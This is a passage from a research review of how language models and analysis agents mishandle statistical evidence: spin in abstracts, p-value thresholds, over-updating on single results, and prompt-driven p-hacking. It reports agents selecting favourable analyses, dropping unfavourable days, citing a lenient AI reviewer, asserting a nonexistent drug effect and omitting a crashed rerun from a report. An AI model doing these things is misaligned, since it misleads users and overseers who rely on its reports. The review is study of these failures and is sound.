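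The ideal gap may be above zero, because the two versions sometimes contain different facts. In a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer, treatment A did not significantly delay progression (p = 0.43). The original abstract stressed that responses lasted longer with treatment A (p < 0.01) and concluded that it was at least as effective as the comparator. The neutral version kept the result on duration but added figures on deaths and treatment failure, which showed no advantage. Those figures could reasonably lead a careful reader to rate the treatment a little lower, but a gap nearly five times that of the experts is harder to justify.

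Yun and colleagues give examples of abstracts that rely on subgroups and on secondary outcomes, but do not count how many of the 30 rely on either. The closest match to the invented trial is a study of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. With intervention A added, the overall detection rate rose from 19.9% to 21.8%, a nonsignificant increase (p = 0.143). The spun version highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the rate rose from 11.4% to 14.4%, and described this increase as clinically meaningful. GPT-4o Mini gave the spun version 7 out of 10 and the neutral version 3.

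The p-value for that subgroup was 0.035, but it came from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction. The usual two-sided test would have given about 0.07, which misses the conventional 0.05 threshold. The model still raised its rating by four points because of this subgroup.

This pair comes close to adding a subgroup result to a null trial, but the wording and the conclusion changed along with the evidence. A cleaner experiment would add or remove only the sentence reporting the subgroup result. It could also vary whether the abstract mentions the other subgroups.

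A model can also repeat a subgroup claim when it rewrites an abstract for the public. Yun and colleagues asked the models to explain each abstract in terms a ten-year-old could understand. Given the spun version of a leukaemia trial abstract, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that survival was similar in both arms but added that girls on treatment A did better than boys. Given the neutral version, it wrote only that treatment A was no better.

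Three models then rated the benefit described in these summaries. Their ratings of the spun and neutral versions differed by an average of 2.5 to 4.3 points, depending on the model. The raters were themselves susceptible to spin, so these figures do not show how much the summaries would mislead a patient.

### Recognising spin without discounting it

A model could recognise spin and still be influenced by it. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether each abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but it still rated the treatments 2.5 points higher in the spun versions. The average accuracy across models was 67%, partly because some gave the same answer for every abstract.

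Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the models use their ability to detect spin. They added the model's own earlier judgement about spin to the prompt, added the correct judgement, or asked the model to check for spin and then rate the treatment in the same response. In all three prompts, they explained that spin can involve emphasising a subgroup or secondary outcome, and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts containing spin. The table shows the remaining gap in the benefit rating.

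| Model | Original prompt | Own judgement supplied | Correct judgement supplied | Check, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.63 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.93 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 4.10 | 3.97 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 4.33 | 1.60 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 1.14 |

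Having the models check for spin first worked best on average, even though supplying the correct judgement gave them better information. This is possibly because some models flagged spin in both the spun and neutral versions and lowered both ratings, which would shrink the gap without the models interpreting the evidence any better. Yun and colleagues found that checking first helped even models that were poor at detecting spin, which fits this explanation. AlpaCare overcorrected, rating the treatments lower in the spun versions than in the neutral ones.

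The remedies were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. Supplying the correct judgement reduced the gap from 1.99 points to 1.05, but supplying the model's own left it at 2.00. Checking first helped less than it had on the cancer trials. A general warning about spin is therefore an unreliable safeguard, especially if the model has to identify the spin itself.

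### Either side of 0.05

Even without spin, the age band in the invented trial would stand out as the only result with a p-value below 0.05. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) examined whether models treat that threshold as a boundary between an effect and no effect. Dichotomania is the habit of sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant" and treating the two groups as different in kind.

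In one experiment, 12 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models answered questions that had previously misled academic researchers. One question said that 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The model had to choose whether another patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A than on B, or whether it was impossible to tell. Each model answered 100 times at each of ten p-values, including 0.049 and 0.051.

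Those two p-values represent almost the same evidence. If there was no reason beforehand to favour either drug, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, which gives 97.55% at 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Yet all the ChatGPT and Gemini models changed their answers at the threshold, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. McShane and colleagues consider "A is more likely" the correct answer at both values. "Nobody can tell" could be a defensible, cautious reading of a single trial, but only for someone who also gives that answer at 0.049.

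The habit was weaker when the models had to choose which drug to prescribe, and several then favoured drug A on both sides of the threshold. It also appeared where p-values were irrelevant. In one question, patients in group A lived for 8.2 months on average and those in group B for 7.5, and the models had to say which group of participants had lived longer. In 776 of about 3,000 attempts across all the prompts and p-values, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that there was no difference.

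McShane and colleagues tried giving the models the American Statistical Association's advice not to base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. This did not help and may have made the problem worse. They suggest that mentioning thresholds may have made the models focus more on them. The reasoning model o3-mini also changed its answers when the p-value crossed 0.05, on both the prediction and the prescribing questions. All these models are old by now, so the results are better evidence of how the error works than of how common it is.

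In the invented trial, a model with this habit would read p = 0.78 overall and p = 0.39 in the neighbouring age band as "no effect", but p = 0.03 at ages 60 to 64 as "an effect". The last result would then seem to need its own explanation. McShane and colleagues showed the models one comparison at a time, so they did not test whether the habit leads to fixation. The habit might even prevent fixation if a model treated the overall "no effect" as final and ignored the subgroups.

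Dropping the threshold would not be enough either. The same formula that treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 alike gives a 98.5% probability that the drug helps people aged 60 to 64, because it assumes that large and small effects were equally plausible beforehand. If true subgroup deviations instead have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, the probability is about 74%.

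### How far one result moves a belief

To measure whether a model gives one result too much weight, researchers need to know what it believed before and after seeing that result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, EDB-Bio. The benchmark uses published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits.

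Each case has a hypothesis, such as "this drug increases the activity of this gene in this type of cell", and a real result that supports it or fails to. The researchers hide that result and show the model others. Some are closely related, such as results for the same drug in different cells, and some are irrelevant. The model then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. For 256 cases in each field, the researchers asked for an estimate with no results, then with one, then two, and so on up to 16. Each estimate came from a separate prompt, so the model did not see its previous one.

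Igoe and colleagues measure the change between successive answers in odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of evidence of a new result is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before).

Changes in belief are measured in decibans. A move from 50% (odds of 1) to 80% (odds of 4) is about 6 decibans. This scale allows a fair comparison between models that start from different beliefs, because by Bayes' rule, a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false should add 3 decibans whether the model started at 5% or 50%.

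To see whether such a move is too large, suppose a model goes from 50% to 80% in 100 cases, and the hypothesis is true in 60 of them. In another 100 cases, the model starts at 50% and stays there after the new result, and the hypothesis is true in 50. The real odds in the first group are 1.5 times those in the second, a difference of 1.8 decibans. The model moved by 6 decibans when the evidence justified only 1.8, so the slope of real change against stated change is about 0.3. The slope is 1 when updates are the right size, below 1 when the model overreacts, and above 1 when it reacts too little.

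Under the shrinkage assumption, someone who knew only the invented trial's overall result would give about a 58% chance that the drug helps people aged 60 to 64. Seeing the age-band result should raise this to about 74%, a change of roughly 3 decibans. A model that raised it to 98.5% would move by about 17 decibans.

Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this task, and only this model's confidence interval included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they queried in July 2026, had slopes between these. Their confidence intervals excluded 1, so chance variation in the choice of cases does not easily explain their overreaction.

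Randomness in the answers explains some of the apparent overreaction. A model may give 40% on one attempt and 50% on the next with the same evidence, and the method counts that change as an update. Igoe and colleagues warn that this lowers the slope and exaggerates overreaction. Randomness cannot be the only cause, because another version of Qwen3 that they trained to output a single fixed probability had a slope of 0.41.

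### Low probabilities and broad summaries

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted, but the probabilities they gave hypotheses were too low on average, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. Half the hypotheses in the chosen cases were true, and both models' probabilities averaged less than 50%.

The table below gives two measures for each model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a false one. The trained versions of Qwen3 are called Ibis0.

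| Model | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones, but their probabilities were less accurate overall than a constant estimate of 50%.

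The low probabilities may partly reflect sensible background knowledge. Only about one result in ten is positive in the original data on drugs and on cancer genes, and a model using that base rate would start well below 50%. In the genetic data, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Claude Opus 5 was much better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.202. Telling the models to assume a 50% starting probability improved their calibration somewhat but worsened their rankings.

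A model that starts with a low probability can still overreact. It could begin at 10%, jump to 40% after one significant result, and fall back after the next. Claude Opus 5 overreacted to individual results, but the full set of evidence moved it only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average (equivalent to going from 50% to 58%), the least of any model. The jump matters more for fixation than the average movement does, because a fixated reader stops at the result that caused the jump.

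The models also gave too much weight to some broad evidence. In the drug data, one item in each case summarised the drug's effect across the whole genome in the relevant cells. Experts had ranked this summary below specific measurements of the gene in question, because it bears only indirectly on what happens to that gene. Claude Opus 5 and every other model except Ibis0 gave the summary disproportionate weight. A model with a general preference for narrow, striking findings would have given it too little weight.

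The genome-wide summary is not equivalent to a trial's primary analysis because it does not directly test the hypothesis. The models' mistake was misjudging relevance, although Igoe and colleagues accept that the experts' ranking may be wrong in places. EDB-Bio measures how much individual results shift a model's judgement in either direction, but it has no equivalent of a null primary result that conflicts with a favourable sub-analysis.

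### Reasoning before and after training

Before training, reasoning improved Qwen3's judgement of evidence, lowering its Brier score from 0.334 to 0.297 and improving its ranking score. This fits the underthinking explanation.

Igoe and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that was highest on average when it reported its actual probability estimate. The versions with and without reasoning both improved greatly, and the one without reasoning ended up slightly ahead. A model with suitable training can therefore weigh this kind of evidence without reasoning. The small difference is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because the two versions also trained for different numbers of steps and on different numbers of sampled answers.

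Reasoning still had one advantage after training. Models tended to give more weight to results early in the list, and reasoning reduced this bias by about 0.5 decibans, as it had before training. In a trial report, such a bias would usually favour the primary result, which tends to come first, but it would favour a subgroup result in an abstract that opens with one.

A model trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third still gave better calibrated probabilities than the untrained model, but it was hardly any better at separating true hypotheses from false ones. Training on gene data might therefore make a model's probabilities about the age band less extreme without teaching it which subgroup effects are plausible.

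### Agreement with systematic reviews

A similar error can occur across several studies, when a model bases its answer on the one trial with a striking result. Systematic reviews are meant to prevent this by assessing all the relevant studies together. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

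The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Reasoning models did not consistently outperform the others. Polzak and colleagues report that the models were overconfident and that all of them, unlike human experts, lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. The models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain.

Overall accuracy counts all mismatches equally, though some are less serious than others. A model that answers "no difference" where the reviewers wrote "uncertain effect" is marked wrong, even though neither answer would lead anyone to recommend the treatment. Answering "higher" because one small trial was significant is a mistake much closer to fixation.

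Accuracy also fell when fewer of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. This could happen because a model relied on a minority of significant studies, such as a single outlier, or because it failed to combine several non-significant ones. For example, five small trials may each show a modest benefit that misses significance, while their combined result is clearly positive. A model that read each trial as "no effect" would then reject a treatment that works. An evaluator would need to check which of the two errors the model had made.

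## Experiments that change the instruction or the assumed belief

An agent that analyses raw data often has information about what its user hopes to find. If it presents the 60-to-64 age band as the main result of the invented trial, it may have misjudged the evidence on its own or given the user the answer they seemed to want. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the data and the question fixed and changing only the prompt. They can state a belief in the prompt, for example that the drug probably works, or ask for a result, such as the best available evidence that the drug works. In most of the experiments so far, asking for a result had the larger effect.

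### Stating a belief or asking for a result

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) compared both kinds of prompt on three datasets. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. On each dataset, all agents had to estimate the same quantity and say whether their analysis supported the hypothesis, but they chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit.

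Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs from four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) using five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger version made this the overriding goal. The share of runs in which the agent found support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest prompt than with the "implausible" prompt on the television data, and 66 points higher on the programming data. The difference between the "implausible" and "plausible" prompts was modest by comparison.

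The two requests told the agent to search widely, including in subgroups, and to lead with the most favourable result it could defend, which is almost an instruction to fixate. The large increase shows that models will follow such an instruction, but it is weak evidence about whether they make the error unprompted.

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to the invented trial, with 640 sessions covering two models, eight prompts and four papers with null results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes that study's findings together with those of Bertran and colleagues. In both studies, some explicit prompts got past the agents' safeguards and produced inflated estimates, while a neutral prompt or a hint of the desired direction changed the estimates only modestly.

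### When a belief is enough

Miao and colleagues argue that a stated belief can be enough. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each agent received an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and a persona, which was a short paragraph stating a belief that real researchers hold. No persona included a request for a particular result.

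In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results so far, and decided what to try next. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 models as the headline finding. Miao and colleagues used four questions with two opposing personas per question, and ran 20 agents for each persona, which gave 160 headline findings.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey data and whose views on immigration were known. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, pro-immigration teams estimated a change in welfare support that was on average 2.8 percentage points more favourable than the anti-immigration teams' estimate. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

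The agents differed much more in how certain their results looked. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant. The opposing agents' average Z-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams, so an agent could make a fairly small disagreement look like strong evidence for its side.

Miao and colleagues tested whether the gap depended on a real signal in the data by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years. In the resulting null data, immigration has no real link to welfare attitudes. The opposing agents still differed by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain, so the choice of analysis was enough to produce a disagreement without a real signal.

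In the first-round logs, the opposing personas' results were nearly identical. The gap between them widened over the following rounds as the personas explored different models, and widened again when they chose their headline findings. On every question, the chosen model fitted the persona better than the average tenth-round model did.

In one pair of reasoning traces, two agents obtained almost the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as consistent evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned a model that would remove them. An analyst could defend either response, but a fair analyst would apply the same scrutiny whichever view the result supported. An agent that believed the drug worked could apply the same double standard to the invented trial, dismissing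 the overall result as the product of crude analysis and accepting the result for the age band.

However, the agents had to fit 100 models and select one to put forward, so they could not make the spread of results their main finding. Agents free to do that might have been less affected by their persona.

### Why reviewers passed the reports

Most of the headline findings looked sound to reviewers. The Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 (86%) after another agent had checked the code and repaired some of the statistical tests. Miao and colleagues also had people with PhD-level statistical training assess 40 of the analyses without telling them that an AI had produced the work. Three people reviewed each analysis, and 31 of the 40 (78%) received a pass from at least two of them.

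To pass, an analysis only had to be free of errors serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. The human reviewers often disagreed about whether an analysis met this standard, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw a summary of the outcome, sample, adjustments and model, with about as much detail as a published paper would contain and no sign of the 99 models the agent had discarded.

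A report on the age band could pass the same kind of review. An alert reviewer might ask why the sample contained only people aged 60 to 64, but could not tell from the summary how many other groups the agent had examined.

An auditor catches more when it can read the whole run. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read full transcripts, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the neutral and belief prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two requests for support. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the differences between prompts but did not remove them. The auditor also rejected runs for other faults, such as invented results and missing confidence intervals, so its rejection rate is not the rate of p-hacking.

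### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to measure how unusual a reported analysis is among those an analyst could have chosen. It is how often a different acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result as extreme as the reported one, whereas a p-value is how often different data would give such a result under the same analysis.

Let t₀ be the reported result, A an analysis, and T(A) the result that A gives on the actual data. Let Π be a probability distribution over the acceptable analyses, reflecting how likely an analyst is to choose each one. Then

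m = 2 × min{Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀]},

where A is drawn at random from Π. The factor of two allows for extreme results in both directions, as in an ordinary two-sided test. If people reported typical analyses from Π, about 5% of their m-values would fall below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues estimated Π for the immigration question by running agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas and recording every model the agents fitted. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, and 71% of them had a negative estimate. They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses from the human teams. One of these had a Z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard, but its m-value was 0.03. Of all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant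 analyses.

Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so part of the excess could come from this difference in methods.

The more basic objection is that the m-value depends on which personas contribute to Π, and including agents prone to fixation makes a fixated result harder to detect. Suppose neutral agents produce 100 acceptable analyses of the invented trial, and only one shows a benefit as strong as the age band's. The m-value is 2 × 1/100, or 0.02, so the result looks like an outlier. If agents that believe in the drug and search subgroups for evidence then contribute another 100 analyses, ten of which show a benefit that strong, the m-value rises to 2 × 11/200, or 0.11, and the result no longer stands out.

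Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts, and say that anyone reporting one should also report how they obtained it. When they rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This suggests that the choice of model matters little for this question, but it does not show which personas to include.

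A small m-value is also only weak evidence that a result is wrong. The best analysis of a difficult dataset may be one that few analysts think of, and a common mistake will produce an unremarkable m-value. For the age band, the m-value would mainly show that the subgroup was an unusual choice. Deciding whether the choice was justified still requires the interaction test, the number of comparisons and outside evidence.

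### Estimates and verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question to find out where a prompt takes effect. They distinguish the estimates an agent obtains from its verdict on whether those estimates support the hypothesis. Fixation happens when the agent moves from the estimates to the verdict.

They ran two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. The first prompt was neutral. The second described the agent as believing that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and as favouring tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

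| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The changes in verdict were also small enough to be due to chance.

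Asking Claude Code for supporting results changed its verdict in most runs but changed its estimates only slightly. The share of its statistical models with a significantly negative estimate rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The request may have had a modest real effect on the estimates, but one far too small to explain the rise in supportive verdicts from 2 to 18.

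Even under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, so a typical run would contain about ten significantly negative estimates among many that were not. An agent looking for support could find it among these estimates without changing its analysis. In one run, Claude Code acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarised the results. The primary analysis in its plan was a test on a composite index, which was not significant, but it relied instead on a looser count of individual results. Setting aside a null primary result for a more convenient reading is very close to fixation.

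Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as at least four of six outcomes being significantly negative. Under the request, only eight did. In at least ten of the other 12 runs, Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

The figures suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Under the neutral prompt, both supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the request, at most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. A written rule protects a conclusion only if it is strict enough and the agent follows it.

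In the neutral runs, Claude Code supported the hypothesis 10% of the time and Codex 15%, compared with 8 of 72 human teams (11%). There is no sign in these figures that the two agents favour a positive conclusion much more often than people do when nobody asks for one. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data, so a supportive verdict is not necessarily an error.

The evidence for the split between estimates and verdicts comes mainly from one agent and one question. The paper also describes the request inconsistently. In the methods section, it is an instruction to audit an earlier null result, but in the wording quoted elsewhere, it is a request for results that fit the hypothesis.

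These results seem to conflict with those of Miao and colleagues, whose agents did respond to a belief, but the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged over all the models in each run, whereas Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and looked only at the model each agent chose. An average over all models would miss much of the effect of that final choice.

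### Inability and bias

When a model gives a supportive verdict under pressure, that verdict alone doesn't show whether the model could have reached the right one. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, addressed this by creating data with a known answer. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. After the mergers, prices gradually rose by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and did not change in three other departments. By the end, the average increase across all six departments was about 4.2%. A competent analysis that pooled every department and month would give roughly 2%.

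Fourteen models analysed these data under three prompts. One asked whether mergers raised prices, one asked the model to show that they did, and one asked it to show that they did not. Allen and Peterson define intelligence as accuracy under the neutral prompt, and integrity as the stability of the estimates when the user wants to see no increase. They measured the loss of integrity as

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate.

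A model whose estimate falls from 2% to 0.5% scores 0.75, and one whose estimate does not change scores zero. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but their estimates fell sharply under pressure. Allen and Peterson conclude that intelligence and integrity can trade off, perhaps because a model that can analyse the data in more ways has more options for producing an answer that pleases the user.

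The integrity measure makes some weak models look good, because a model that gives an absurd estimate of 12% under both prompts counts as perfectly stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that simpler models may be too crude to show framing effects.

Their scoring also mixes estimates with verdicts, because they recorded an estimate of zero whenever a response concluded there was no effect. Suppose a model calculates 1.8% under both prompts, but calls it a real increase under the neutral prompt and no meaningful effect under the pressure prompt. Its recorded estimate would drop from 1.8% to zero, although only the verdict changed. The apparent shift in estimates may therefore partly reflect the same change in interpretation that Alizadeh and colleagues observed in Claude Code.

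Distinguishing inability from bias is useful in studying fixation because the remedies differ. A model that recommends the drug to people aged 60 to 64 under a neutral prompt needs better statistical judgement. If it recommends the drug to that group for a hopeful user but not under a neutral prompt, it already has the judgement, and neutral wording may be enough to correct its answer.

The audits by Bertran and colleagues show both problems. This table gives the percentage of runs that the auditor rejected.

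| Model | Neutral prompt | Strongest request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could nearly always produce an acceptable analysis, but often failed to when the prompt demanded support. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed much more often than Sonnet under the neutral prompt, and its results changed little when support was demanded. This resembles the trade-off that Allen and Peterson describe, but Qwen3 Coder is an exception because it already had a high rejection rate and still deteriorated the most.

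The hospital data also differ from the invented trial in that their subgroup effects are real. A model could hide the price increases by pooling all six departments, which would dilute them. Training a model to discount every subgroup result would therefore replace fixation with a different error.

### Are newer models harder to steer?

The studies appeared within about six months of each other, and their results do not form a simple trend.

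| Study | Models | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Peterson, February 2026 | Fourteen, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Not tested | Large for several of the most accurate models |
| Bertran and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Modest | Large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | None detected | Very large for Claude's verdicts, small for GPT-5.5 |
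| Miao and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Clear gap between opposite beliefs | Not tested |

GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each faced a different test, so GPT-5.5's apparent robustness compared with the other two may not mean that OpenAI's models became harder to steer. GPT-5.5 never had to choose one headline result from 100 models. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Claude model in the group, kept its verdict when given a belief but reversed it in most runs when asked for supporting results. A model's resistance to one kind of prompt is thus a poor guide to its resistance to another. A fair comparison of generations would give old and new models the same task with both kinds of prompt.

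## Observations of research and analysis systems in use

People who use an analysis agent at work bring their own data and hopes, and usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. Reports of such use can show that a failure happens and sometimes what prompted it, but rarely how often it happens, because that requires counting all the sessions in which it could have happened.

### Dropping the bad days

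*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta built to help staff with A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows one version of a product to a random group of users and another version to the rest, then compares a metric such as purchases. The agent's language model chooses which analyses to run, but fixed code computes every figure it reports.

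This design guards against invented numbers, but the model can still choose a misleading analysis. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users had asked for this kind of help and occasionally got it. One asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Another named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for a valid reason to remove it.

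A seven-day window is a sub-analysis, just like an age band. If a product change does nothing, a four-week experiment still has about a 19% chance of a significant result in at least one of its four weeks (1 − 0.95^4). The window can also start on any of 22 days, which raises the chance further. Removing a single day may also be enough to make a result significant. In a two-week experiment with equally noisy days, dropping the worst day would typically lower the p-value from 0.11 to about 0.04.

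Excluded days in a log do not prove fixation, because there can be a good reason to exclude them. When a user asked about a strange metric, the same agent took ten minutes to discover that the system double-counted the metric on days when experiment versions rotated. An analyst could properly correct or exclude those days, because the reason for doing so would apply whichever version benefited.

Daley and colleagues do not report how many sessions there were or how many were affected. They attribute the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. This explanation fits the finding that agents respond strongly to requests for a particular result. But Daley and colleagues do not separate sessions in which the user asked for a favourable result from any in which the agent offered one unprompted, so it is unclear how the agent behaves when the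 user expresses no preference.

The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. People debugging a problem may look anywhere, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began. The team reports no figures on whether the audit has reduced p-hacking, and the audit happens after the session, when the user has already seen the favourable result.

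### Agents that gave up their best claims

Complete logs allow a closer look at a few projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

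Before the experiments, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick, but when the researchers read the logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the tests didn't support them. In one project, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the negative result. Instead of making it the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

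The agents' overclaims were mostly about negative results. One agent had to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After its early attempts failed, the agent argued that no detector using the model's internal signals could work. The human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The error resembles reading p = 0.78 in the invented trial as proof that the drug is useless. The agents had to deliver a paper, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have encouraged the negative-results paper.

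Both agents also handled feedback in a way that looks more like fixation. They sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early versions. The others were far more critical, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both agents still gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

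One human reviewer thought the other paper's results clearly came from choices made after the fact. This is consistent with the clean logs, since an agent can make many such choices without hiding any. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that agents under pressure to publish sometimes report null results.

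### A drug effect that was not there

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) compares a model's findings with a published analysis, a check that field reports lack. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 records on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. In one of its 17 summaries, the model wrote that the choice of drug significantly affected how soon patients reached good vision and that one drug was superior. The published analysis had found no such effect.

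The researchers suggest that the agent either invented the significance or over-interpreted its result. Only over-interpretation could be an example of fixation. Another summary departed from the published analysis by reporting no significant drug effect on any of the three outcomes, so the errors did not all favour a positive finding.

In a different run, the agent's script crashed. The agent fixed the script, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Fixing broken code is harmless, but if an agent leaves reruns out of its report, readers can't tell whether it reran an analysis to get a better p-value.

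### Choosing the winner by its test score

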